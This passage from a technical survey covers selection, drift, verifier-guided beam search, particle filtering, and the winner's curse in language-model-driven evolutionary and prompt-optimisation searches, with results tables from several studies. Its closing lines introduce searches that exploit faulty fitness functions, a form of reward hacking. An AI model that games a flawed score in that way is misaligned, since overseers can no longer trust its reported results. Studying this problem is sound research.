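Selection can also remove good parts of candidates that are poor overall, as it did on the Royal Road functions. Goldberg and Deb describe the same effect in an easy problem where every bit adds a fixed amount to the score. Bits with small contributions can become wrong throughout the population because the early winners had the right values for more important bits and happened to have wrong values elsewhere. Similarly, a travel plan with excellent flights and a poor hotel can spread, while a good hotel disappears along with the badly routed plan that contained it. Mutation then has to restore the lost parts, which can take as long as a jump across a valley if several bits must return together.

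A language model rarely copies a candidate exactly, since each child is a revision. When a population converges prematurely, a family of related candidates takes over, and deleting exact duplicates doesn't prevent this.

### Loss by random drift

A population can become uniform even if every candidate has the same score. Each round of random selection picks some candidates twice and permanently removes those it doesn't pick. Biologists call this genetic drift.

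Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how quickly selection noise makes a population converge by running selection alone on a function that scores every string 100. Under roulette-wheel selection, which fills each place in the next generation with an independent random draw, about 37% of candidates leave no copies in any one generation. A population of 100 random strings became identical after an average of 205 generations. Populations of 200 and 400 took 394 and 818 generations, so the time grows roughly in proportion to population size.

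For a population of 100, drift takes far longer than the nine generations of a tournament takeover. But language model searches often use much smaller populations. If the same proportion holds, all eight partial answers in a particle filter would descend from a single one after about 16 rounds of resampling, even if the reward model rated them all equally. Long mathematical answers can have hundreds of steps, so a filter that resampled at every step could reach this point early in the answer.

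Much of this loss is avoidable. *Stochastic universal selection* gives each candidate a segment of a line proportional to its chance of selection. It then uses one random number to place evenly spaced pointers along the line, and each pointer selects the candidate whose segment it lands on. A candidate that should receive 2.2 copies on average gets either two or three. When all scores are equal, every candidate gets exactly one copy. In the experiments by Gulayeva and colleagues, no population under this scheme became uniform within the 100,000-generation limit. Researchers on particle filters call the same procedure *systematic resampling*.

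Better sampling only prevents the diversity loss that happens by chance. It makes selection follow the scores more closely, so a candidate that scores much higher than the rest still takes over.

### Beam search over unfinished answers

Beam search and particle filtering also select from a population, but its members are unfinished answers. The model continues each copy of a partial answer differently, so the survivors can look different even when they share the same opening steps. If all the survivors come from one partial answer and its opening steps contain a mistake, every final answer will contain that mistake.

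Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which generates independent answers. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on the school problems of GSM8K and the competition problems of MATH. At each step, beam search generated eight continuations of every partial answer it was keeping, used a verifier to score them all, and kept the top eighth. One type of verifier estimated the chance of reaching the right final answer, and the other, a process reward model, judged whether the steps were correct.

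The researchers measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer was right. With a single finished answer, beam search was clearly better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, the process reward model gave beam search a lead of more than 20 percentage points, but the lead disappeared by 16 answers, and beam search was about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, with the other verifier, repeated sampling moved ahead at 4 answers and led by about 20 points at 32.

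The results for DeepSeekMath on MATH show how this depends on difficulty. Each number is the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points:

| Problem level | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | Process reward model, 1 answer | Process reward model, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
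| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 5, after training on levels 1–4 only | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Beam search did worst on hard problems, where guidance should be most useful, even though it had the advantage of generating about eight times as much text for each finished answer.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed beam searches that kept eight of 64 partial answers at each step. They counted a partial answer as valid if the model could still reach the right result from it in at least one of 16 attempts on MATH, or one of four on GSM8K. If a search produced valid partial answers at some step but kept none of them, they blamed selection. If it produced no valid partial answers at some step, they blamed the model that generated them. Selection accounted for 80.0% of DeepSeekMath's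 failures on MATH and 77.1% of Mistral's. On GSM8K the figures were 88.6% and 83.5%.

These percentages probably overstate somewhat how much the verifier is at fault. A partial answer with a serious error counts as valid if the model recovers from it once in 16 attempts, and a good verifier might reasonably rank it low. Still, the failures were too frequent for this to explain them all.

Generating more candidates didn't help much either, which suggests that the verifier's scores were the main problem. When Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 first steps per problem, the share of problems with at least one valid step kept rising, but the share in which the verifier selected a valid step rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. If the verifier had ranked the steps correctly, extra candidates could only have improved the selection.

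Yu and colleagues also tried choosing partial answers at random with a softmax over the scores. Compared with taking the verifier's top eight, this raised the chance of keeping a valid partial answer by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on level 5 problems after training on easier ones. Both gains came at a temperature of 10, where the choice is nearly random because a partial answer scoring 1 is only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. The top eight probably did worse because they resemble one another and share the same mistakes, whereas eight random picks are more varied. However, the test covered only single selection steps, and a whole search run this way would gain little from having a verifier.

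Coverage also favors repeated sampling because it equals accuracy only if an exact checker can pick out the right answer, as in formal theorem proving. A user who has to choose among 32 independent answers with the same imperfect verifier would lose part of the advantage. The models and verifiers were small by current standards, and Yu and colleagues didn't test whether larger verifiers reduce the problem.

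### Particle filtering and entropic annealing

Particle filtering selects at random, but its population can collapse almost as quickly as a beam. Giannone, Xu and colleagues study this collapse, known as *particle impoverishment*, in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*. They took partial answers of 1,000 tokens to 128 mathematics problems and found that the process reward model's scores were consistently too high compared with how often the language model went on to finish correctly.

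Large differences between early scores distort the search when they only weakly predict which answer will turn out to be right. Overconfidence alone wouldn't distort it, because if the reward model overrated every partial answer by the same factor, their relative chances of selection would stay the same.

The *effective sample size* measures how far selection has concentrated on a few partial answers. If w₁ to w_N are their chances of selection, which add up to 1, then

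ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

Four partial answers with equal chances of being drawn have an effective sample size of 4. Giannone and colleagues give an example where the chances are 0.96, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.01, and the effective sample size is 1.08. If the draws are independent, there is an 85% chance that copies of the first partial answer fill all four places in the next round.

Their remedy, *entropic annealing*, flattens the chances when this happens early in an answer. Each round works as follows:

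1. The language model extends every partial answer by one step, and the process reward model scores the results.
2. The algorithm converts the scores into chances of selection and calculates the effective sample size as a fraction of N.
3. If this fraction is below 0.5, the algorithm sets a temperature of (1 − t/T) divided by the fraction, where t is the current step and T the total number of steps. The temperature is never less than 1.
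4. It raises each chance to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Systematic resampling then chooses which partial answers continue.

In the example, the fraction is 1.08/4 = 0.27. One tenth of the way through the answer, the temperature is 0.9/0.27, or about 3.3, which changes the chances from 96%, 1%, 2% and 1% to about 55%, 14%, 17% and 14%. The leading partial answer then gets two or three of the four places, so at least one other survives. The temperature falls as the answer gets longer. The researchers used annealing only for the first half of the steps in their experiments.

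They tested the method with two Qwen2.5 models on subsets of 128 problems from four benchmarks. The numbers are percentages of problems solved:

| Benchmark | 1.5B model: ordinary filter | 1.5B model: with annealing | 7B model: ordinary filter | 7B model: with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.75 | 93.75 | 96.20 | 95.80 |
| MATH500 | 60.15 | 66.42 | 70.31 | 71.09 |
| DeepMath | 22.65 | 25.00 | 34.37 | 35.93 |
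| Omni-MATH | 8.59 | 10.15 | 10.15 | 10.93 |

The smaller model's six-point gain on MATH500 is convincing. Averages over three runs show nearly the same gain, with a spread of about 1.5 points. The larger model's small loss on GSM8K is within that spread, but so are most of its gains.

On AIME 2024, a set of 30 harder competition problems, annealing lowered the smaller model's success rate from 6% to 3% with two or four partial answers, but raised it from 10% to 20% with 16. These results suggest the opposite of Giannone and colleagues' conclusion that the method helps most when the search has few partial answers. The rule for starting annealing explains why it didn't help with two. Their effective sample size can't fall below 1, which is half the number of partial answers, so annealing almost never starts.

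The two filters also differ in how they choose survivors. The researchers describe the ordinary filter as drawing each survivor independently and the new one as using systematic resampling, so part of the improvement may come from less drift. The new filter was also slower. With 32 partial answers on AIME 2024, it averaged 272 seconds per problem, compared with 198 for the ordinary filter and 117 for best-of-N.

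To make selection less short-sighted, the algorithm can optionally look one step ahead. The model writes one further step for each partial answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm multiplies the chance of selection by that score before discarding the extra step. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 32 partial answers, this raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved from 26% to 30%, while the ordinary filter solved 20%.

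Annealing works if the reward model's early scores exaggerate real differences, or if its later scores are more reliable. Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that it can't correct scores that are consistently wrong. If the reward model overrates one style of reasoning throughout, annealing delays that style's spread, but ordinary selection resumes halfway through the answer and the style can still take over.

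### Mutation that returns to the same designs

In a classical evolutionary algorithm, mutation eventually restores whatever selection and drift have removed, because random changes can produce any bit or instruction again. A language model is much more likely to write some designs than others, so it may keep producing ones the population already has.

Gurkan and colleagues found severe convergence even without selection when they had models modify a small program 300 times in a row. In 87% of the 150 chains, the model visited fewer than 20 different program structures, so over 93% of the modifications in those chains led back to a structure that had already appeared. In most chains, the model produced nearly all the variety in the first 50 to 100 steps. The classical operator reached far more structures and about 270 different programs per chain.

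In a real search, the model's biases would add to the losses from takeover and drift. They could also make separate populations less useful than they look, because if the model tends to produce the same few designs, each population may converge on them independently. Gurkan and colleagues cite an analysis of another program-evolving system in which independent runs tended to end with structurally similar solutions.

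It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary programming. The language had only three control instructions, four sensors and four actions, though the classical operator's results show that the model left much of it unexplored. Real programming languages offer many more possibilities, and models are trained on far more examples of them. That could make a model's changes more inventive or strengthen its tendency to produce standard solutions.

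The measure of structure also ignores swaps such as "left" for "right", which can completely change what an agent does. A chain with two structures and 50 programs might therefore contain plenty of useful variety. The prompts included no task or scores, so nothing in them encouraged a different approach. In both model families that the researchers tested with reasoning switched on, the reasoning version produced more variety, which matters because many current models reason before they answer.

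Work on other kinds of output suggests that the small language isn't the only cause. Gurkan and colleagues describe experiments in which models paraphrased a text over and over and often ended up alternating between two versions. In another experiment they describe, 700 chains that repeatedly turned text into images and back converged on 12 visual themes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, studied the same question in searches that used selection. They ran each of 15 models twice on each of eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing, finding formulas and designing rules for packing boxes. Each run had 30 generations of ten new candidates, with parents drawn from the top fifth of the population. They measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the most similar earlier candidate.

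Novelty didn't predict which models would do best. The successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated their search on one region, while weaker models kept moving between distant regions. On a route through 60 cities, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B started with similar ability. Gemini narrowed its search and kept improving, whereas Mistral continued to produce novel routes that were no better. Across all runs, novelty made an improvement more likely only if the search was already fairly concentrated.

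More variety does not always help a search. Low variety is harmful when the population settles in a poor region, but a search refines its best solutions by concentrating on a good region. The results of Gurkan and colleagues show that some models are unlikely to bring back a necessary design if selection has removed it, but they don't by themselves show that a model will be bad at evolutionary search.

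The evidence from Zhang and colleagues has limits too. Their best predictor of success was how often a run improved on its own best score, which is close to restating success, since runs that improve often usually finish higher. Better models may also concentrate their search and improve more often because they understand the task, without either causing the other. Mixing models within a search did change the outcome in the expected direction, which is evidence that small refinements help cause success. But 30 generations is a short run, and a search can improve steadily for that long in a region that doesn't contain the best solution.

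## Noisy scores and the winner's curse

A search can keep its variety and still return the wrong candidate because the scores it compares are noisy. The candidate with the highest measured score is usually both good and lucky, so its score is too high on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. This bias arises even though random noise favours no particular kind of answer and averages to zero over many scorings.

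### Why the best-measured candidate disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest estimate tends to overstate the true value even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks that investment and trusts its estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than expected.

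The choice does no harm in this example because all three investments are equally good. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. When they are one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best investment 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. At two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), in which Smith and Winkler fixed a simulation error that had made the curse look much weaker. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

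The same calculation works for a group of K candidates in a search. Let the candidates' true qualities vary around the group's average with standard deviation s, and let each scoring add independent noise with standard deviation e. If both follow a normal distribution, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The best of them leads the group's average by

measured lead = κ × √(s² + e²)

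where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

Only part of this lead is real. On average, that part equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences:

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

true lead = h² × measured lead

Animal breeders know this as the breeder's equation, R = h²S. If a farmer breeds only from the heaviest animals, the offspring will be heavier than average, but by less than their parents were, because some of the parents' weight came from good feed or luck. S is how far the parents' average weight exceeds the herd's, R is how far the offspring's average exceeds it, and h² is the fraction of S that carries over to the offspring.

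For example, suppose four candidates have true qualities with a spread of 2 points, and the verifier's noise has a spread of 4. The measured scores then have a spread of √20, or about 4.5 points, and the winner's score is about 4.6 points above the group's average. Since h² is 4/20, or 0.2, about 0.9 points of that lead reflect true quality and the other 3.7 come from noise.

Drawing sixteen candidates instead of four raises the measured lead to 7.9 points and the true lead to 1.6. The measured lead overstates the true lead by more, but the selected answer is still better. More selection pressure therefore helps when noise is normally distributed, though heavy-tailed errors can eliminate this benefit.

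### Resampling, population size and the incumbent's score

*Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) surveys the classical remedies for noise. One is resampling, which means scoring each candidate n times and using the average. This divides the noise by √n if the scorings are independent. Another is to use a larger population, so that promising regions contain many similar candidates and a lucky score for one tends to be offset by an unlucky score for a neighbour.

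Both remedies use up evaluations, so a search has to divide its budget between them. With the same spreads of 2 and 4 points as before, 64 scorings could go to many candidates or to a few:

| Use of 64 scorings | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates, one scoring each | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 16 candidates, four scorings each | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 4 candidates, 16 scorings each | 2.3 | 1.8 |

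The middle option finds the best candidate here, although the first option's reported score looks much better. With less noise, the best split would have more candidates and fewer scorings of each. Writing a new candidate with a language model often takes more compute than scoring one, which favours fewer candidates and more scorings of each.

This trade-off helps explain why the older literature gives conflicting advice. Jin and Branke describe one study, of a genetic algorithm, that favoured larger populations, and an analysis by Hans-Georg Beyer that favoured more scorings on a simple function. Beyer analysed an *evolution strategy*, a type of evolutionary algorithm that usually works on lists of real numbers. Later work by Dirk Arnold and Beyer again favoured larger parent populations, for strategies that average several parents to make a child. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably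 Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proved that, in searches on bit strings, fairly small populations can tolerate much more noise than a single candidate can, without a longer running time.

In a search that always keeps its best candidate, this *incumbent* probably won its place partly through luck. If the search stores the lucky score, it may reject better candidates for a long time. The obvious remedy is to score the incumbent again at each comparison.

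Re-scoring the parent can make the search worse. *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, by Arnold and Beyer, analysed a strategy with one parent and one child on a simple quadratic function. Without re-scoring, the parent's score was too high and fewer children replaced it, but the search performed better. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) reports a similar result for bit strings. On a function that counts the ones before a string's first zero, a simple search that never re-scored the parent performed about as well as it did without noise, even when the noise was fairly strong. With re-scoring, it performed poorly even on small problems.

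An inflated score can help the search. Suppose the noise in each scoring has a standard deviation of 4 points, and one child is truly 4 points better than the incumbent while another is 4 points worse. If the search re-scores the incumbent, it accepts the better child 76% of the time and the worse one 24% of the time, a ratio of about three to one. If it keeps a stored score that is 6 points too high, it accepts the better child only 31% of the time and the worse one 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about fifty to one. The inflated score slows the search but makes it less likely to accept worse children, which matters most when nearly all children are worse than their parent.

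### Prompts scored on a small set of questions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies these effects in a search where a language model improves its own instructions. A run starts with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each generation, the model reads the current instruction and four mistakes it made using it, then writes four new versions. A program checks each version's answers to a small set of questions. Under *greedy acceptance*, the best version replaces the current instruction if it gets more answers right.

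The checking is exact, so the noise comes from the choice of questions. With only 16 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by more than 6 points. Like most such systems, the search uses the same questions in every generation.

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses and tests before running the main experiment. It used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks. TREC asks the model to sort questions into 50 types, Banking77 to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types, and GSM8K to solve school mathematics problems. Each setting had eight runs of 20 generations. A separate set of 600 questions, which the search never used, measured the real improvement. The results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were:

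| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by, 16 questions | Final score too high by, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the reported score rose by an average of 12.5 points in the small-set runs, although the instructions became slightly worse. A larger set always made the reported score more accurate, but it led to clearly better instructions only on TREC.

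One reason for the large overstatements is that most of the model's proposals were harmful. Hu and Tang found this in separate runs where they scored every version on the 600 extra questions. The first rewrite of the short starting instruction often helped, especially on TREC. Depending on the setting, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average one lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the proposals hardly changed this.

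When most proposals are harmful, the ones that pass do so mostly because of noise. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 4 points and the noise in its measured gain has a standard deviation of 4 points. It will look like an improvement only about 16% of the time, but when it does, its measured gain will average about 2 points. This bias adds to the ordinary winner's curse, which inflates the score of the best proposal in a group before the search decides whether to accept it.

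The breeder's equation described the group itself well. With 16 questions, the best rewrite's true lead over its group was 1% to 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. The equation predicted this fraction with an average error of 0.06 across nine settings and several set sizes. Hu and Tang took the spreads for this prediction from the same runs, so the test is better evidence that the equation has the right form than that it could forecast a new search.

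### Lock-in

Because the questions stay the same, the incumbent keeps its lucky score when it is compared with later rewrites. If that score is 12 points too high, a rewrite that doesn't share the luck has to be 12 points better than the incumbent to match it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. In the runs with 16 questions, the incumbent's inflation, measured relative to the starting instruction's own error, grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 after the tenth.

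It is hard to say how many good rewrites the search loses this way. In runs with 256 questions, the share of rewrites that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% after the tenth. But the share that really improved accuracy by more than 1.8 points, about the smallest gain detectable with the 600 questions, fell almost as steeply, from 32% to 2.3%. The search may have stopped mainly because the model was rarely producing better rewrites by then.

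Removing lock-in didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. They drew new questions for each generation of a TREC search with 64 questions, so a lucky score from an earlier generation couldn't affect later comparisons. The search accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 when it kept the same questions, and a larger share of them were harmful. Its final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with the same questions. This is weak evidence by itself, because each method had only three runs and the runs with new questions also produced fewer valid rewrites. It does agree with the theoretical results on re-scoring. In both cases, the explanation is that an incumbent's inflated score blocks many bad changes.

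### Stricter acceptance rules

Another natural response to noise is to demand a larger improvement before accepting a change. If the average proposal is d points worse than the incumbent, and the measurement errors are independent, the rule with the highest expected gain for a single decision accepts only measured gains above

d × e² / s²

If the true spread is 2 points, the noise is 4 points and the average proposal is 2 points worse than the incumbent, the best acceptance threshold is 8 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is best only if the average proposal is as good as the incumbent.

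Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The first applies McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that exactly one of the two versions answers correctly, and accepts the rewrite if its advantage is statistically significant. The second, select-then-confirm, uses half the questions to choose the best rewrite and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. The third, a Bayesian gate, uses a pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and accepts a rewrite if its expected true gain is positive.

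The Bayesian gate's strictness helped in isolated decisions on 16 new questions. The average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average gate decision raised it by 0.28. The gate accepted a rewrite in 8% of cases, compared with 44% under greedy acceptance. Its advantage came mainly from accepting fewer rewrites, since more than half of those it accepted were still harmful.

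In complete runs that reused the same 16 questions, this advantage disappeared. The real gains, in percentage points, were:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test | Select, then confirm | Bayesian gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

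Averaged over all four settings, the Bayesian gate and select-then-confirm ended 2.1 and 1.6 points below greedy acceptance, respectively. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the results make it unlikely that the gate is better on average.

McNemar's test failed because, with 16 questions, a rewrite has to correct at least five more answers than it spoils to be accepted. That is an apparent gain of at least 31 points, so the test accepted just three rewrites in 32 runs. This was harmless on Banking77, where hardly any rewrites helped, but it hurt results on TREC, where the early rewrites were real improvements. The other rules probably gained little because lock-in had already made greedy acceptance strict after the first few generations.

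### Larger sets, broader searches and corrected reports

A larger set of questions reduces the noise but leaves less of the budget for finding new candidates. Hu and Tang tested this trade-off with GEPA, a program that evolves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. At a budget of 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA collected 91 prompts when it used 16 validation questions and only 9 when it used 256. The real gains were almost the same, at 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256, but the reported gains were 45.0 and 17.0 points.

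A second optimizer, MIPROv2, chooses from a fixed pool of proposed instructions, so a small question set doesn't give it more candidates. On TREC, its real gain rose from 5.8 points with 16 questions to 11.4 with 256. Together, these results fit the earlier calculation with 64 scorings. More precise scores help when the candidates are fixed, but a search with noisy scores can compensate by trying many more candidates.

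Statistical correction can make the reported score more accurate. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with four candidates, this reduces the reported lead from 4.6 points to 0.9. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd and colleagues tested such a method in simulations and on real data at Meta, and found that it removed more bias than existing methods.

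If every candidate has the same amount of noise, this correction leaves their order unchanged, so the search makes the same choice but reports a lower score. The correction also can't detect an error that all the candidates share. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, a correction based on the breeder's equation cut the average overstatement of the total gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But in individual settings under greedy acceptance, the corrected figure ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. A check on unused questions avoids this error on average.

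### Noise as a temperature

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, asks where a search ends up if it takes new scores for both the incumbent and the new candidate at every comparison. Some prompt optimizers, including GEPA, do this with a *minibatch*, a small random sample of tasks. The search sometimes accepts a worse candidate by luck, so it never settles on one answer, and its long-run result is described by how often it visits each candidate.

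Li starts with what the model would do without any selection. If every edit were accepted, the search would wander among candidates and visit some more often than others. This long-run pattern is the *mutation equilibrium*, written π₀. Under certain conditions, selection changes it to

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × e^(βf(x))

where f(x) is the true quality of candidate x, and β measures how precise the scores are. Selection by noisy comparison thus tilts the model's own habits towards better candidates, in the same way as a softmax with temperature 1/β.

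The formula follows from balancing the moves between candidates in each direction. Suppose candidate B is better than candidate A by Δ. With one type of noise, the search is e^(βΔ) times as likely to accept a proposed move from A to B as one from B to A. Suppose also that, in the mutation equilibrium, the model proposes both moves equally often. The search then reaches a new balance when B's share relative to A's is e^(βΔ) times what it was in the mutation equilibrium. For other symmetric types of noise, the result holds approximately if each edit changes the quality only slightly.

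Suppose a model without selection would spend 90% of its time on design A and 10% on design B, which is one point better. If β is 2, selection multiplies B's share relative to A's by e², about 7.4, and the search spends 45% of its time on B. If β is 4, it spends 86% of its time on B. A more precise verifier helps, and so does a model that writes good designs more often.

For a search that scores candidates on minibatches of m tasks, Li derives

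β ≈ 1.6 × √m / τ

where τ is the standard deviation, from task to task, of the difference between two candidates' scores. Doubling β therefore takes four times as many tasks. Once the search reaches its balance, further steps don't raise the average quality of the incumbent, however many the budget allows.

### Stored scores and best-of-N in simulation

The balance doesn't exist in the same form if the search stores the incumbent's score. The stored score can only go up, and each new record is more likely to be a lucky one. Li compared the two methods with best-of-N in simulations where children inherited much of their parent's quality. In the table, quality is measured in standard deviations of fresh candidates, and the noise is either as large as that spread or a third as large:

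| Number of scorings | Large noise: best-of-N | Large noise: stored | Large noise: re-scored | Small noise: best-of-N | Small noise: stored | Small noise: re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.45 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
| 512 | 2.16 | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.88 | 6.01 | 3.63 |
| 8,192 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 1.14 | 3.60 | 9.16 | 3.70 |
| 32,768 | 2.92 | 4.26 | 1.13 | 3.92 | 10.41 | 3.64 |

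With large noise, the search that re-scored its incumbent levelled off early and never caught up with best-of-N. With small noise, it was ahead of best-of-N at 512 and 8,192 scorings but had fallen behind again by 32,768. The search that kept stored scores always did better than the one that re-scored, and it eventually beat best-of-N at both noise levels. However, its reported score was badly inflated. With large noise, after 8,192 scorings, the reported score was 3.6 units above the true quality of 3.5.

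The exact crossover points depend on the simulation's model, in which quality has no upper limit. If quality is limited, best-of-N might not overtake the other search at the end. The ranking also depends on the kind of noise. With the kind for which Li's formula is exact, best-of-N levels off too, and repeated editing wins in the long run only if edits lead to better candidates than fresh attempts do.

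A small experiment with a real language model didn't reproduce the advantage of stored scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote programs for packing items into bins, and Li scored each program on between 1 and 64 packing problems. Within 400 evaluations, storing the score was no better than re-scoring. This is probably because re-scoring tests both programs on the same problems, so an unusually hard problem affects them equally. A stored score comes from different problems, which made comparisons almost twice as noisy.

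The stored scores were still inflated. When each scoring used one packing problem, the overstatement was three times as large as the improvement in quality from using 64 problems instead. In the second half of the runs, searches with stored scores accepted at most 1.5 new programs each on average, compared with 5.5 to 13 for the other searches. Hu and Tang's searches combine features of both methods by keeping the incumbent's lucky result while comparing all versions on the same questions.

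### Testing the temperature formula

Li then tested whether the formula could predict the results of real searches. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote bin-packing programs under three instructions, one asking for an improved or alternative version, one for a small edit and one for a complete rewrite. This gave six settings, and a seventh used route planning. For each setting, Li let the model make 100 edits in a row and accepted them all, repeated this 24 times, and used the results to estimate the mutation equilibrium. Li recorded the predicted quality before starting the search.

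The prediction failed. Larger minibatches led to better programs in six of the seven settings, but almost any theory of noisy selection implies that result. On bin packing, searches that edited existing programs achieved 62% to 88% of the predicted gain after 150 steps, while searches that wrote new programs each time achieved 109% to 119%. These differences are at most about a quarter of a percentage point of packing efficiency, but the gains from larger minibatches are also tiny.

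The results suggested that the formula overestimates a search's gain more when children closely resemble their parents in quality. A second test, on two new bin-packing settings, confirmed this pattern. Rewrites, whose quality was unrelated to their parents', achieved 119% of the predicted gain, and small edits achieved 62%. Li had also registered a second formula, for the size of the effect. This formula passed at first, but the analysis had wrongly treated runs that shared proposals as independent. After Li corrected the error, the formula failed for small edits.

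If the searches had only needed more time, those that started from a very good program should have declined to the predicted level and stayed there. In a third test with small edits, Li ran such searches for 300 steps, and they fell below the prediction in all four cases. The searches that started from an ordinary program gave less clear results, and some were still rising towards the prediction.

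An earlier search had chosen that very good program, so it could have been unusual. For a fourth test, Li collected twelve programs of equal measured quality. Searches had selected six, and the model had produced the other six while editing without selection. The main comparison, over the first 50 steps, found no clear difference. Between steps 100 and 150, the programs from searches had lost 0.0019 in quality and the others 0.0003. A gap remained after 300 steps, but removing any one of eight of the twelve programs made it fall short of Li's criterion.

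In the fifth test, the task was to write prompts for a model that counts letters in lists of words. The results reversed the pattern from bin packing. For small edits, the formula predicted an accuracy of 47% and the search reached 76%. For bolder edits, it predicted 67% and the search reached 78%. Li suggests, but didn't test, that the estimate of the mutation equilibrium was poor because editing without selection had made the prompts steadily worse. The best prompt in the sample had an accuracy of 73%, so no prediction based on that sample could have reached 76%.

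The temperature formula therefore helps explain why noise limits a search, but it is not yet useful for predicting how good the result will be. In the tests, searches from different starting points were still at different levels after 300 steps, so a search whose progress has flattened may not have reached its long-run level.

### Errors that averaging can't remove

The most dependable remedy for noise is to gather more independent evidence about each candidate, preferably by testing all candidates on the same questions. This improves the final answer only if the extra scorings don't take the place of too many new candidates. Storing the incumbent's score is reasonable for the search itself, as long as nobody treats that score as a measurement of quality. A stricter acceptance rule is worth considering for a single decision on new questions, but Hu and Tang's results give no reason to expect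 it to improve a whole search that reuses questions.

Scoring each candidate repeatedly helps only to the extent that the errors differ between scorings. In the example with four candidates, averaging 16 independent scorings doubles the winner's true lead, from 0.9 points to 1.8. If the verifier makes the same error every time, the true lead stays at 0.9. If half of the error's variance repeats and half is new each time, 16 scorings raise the true lead to about 1.16 points, and no number of scorings can raise it above 1.19.

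A small set of questions can produce this kind of repeated error even though the error is random in origin. If an instruction always produces the same answers, retesting it on the same 16 questions returns the same score. Adding questions helps because each one provides new evidence about the instruction. A reward model that always gives an answer the same score has no equivalent source of new evidence.

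Jin and Branke distinguish noisy fitness functions from approximate ones. Once built, an approximate function has a fixed error that resampling can't reduce, so the search has to use the true fitness function for at least some evaluations.

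## How evolution exploits a faulty fitness function

An approximate fitness function overrates the same candidates every time it scores them. If such candidates are rare, a search that scores only a few candidates will probably miss them. An evolutionary search scores thousands and breeds from those with the highest scores, so even rare overrated candidates can determine the result. Researchers ran into this problem with simulated creatures and automatic program repair long before anyone evolved programs with language models.

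### Falling creatures and deleted files

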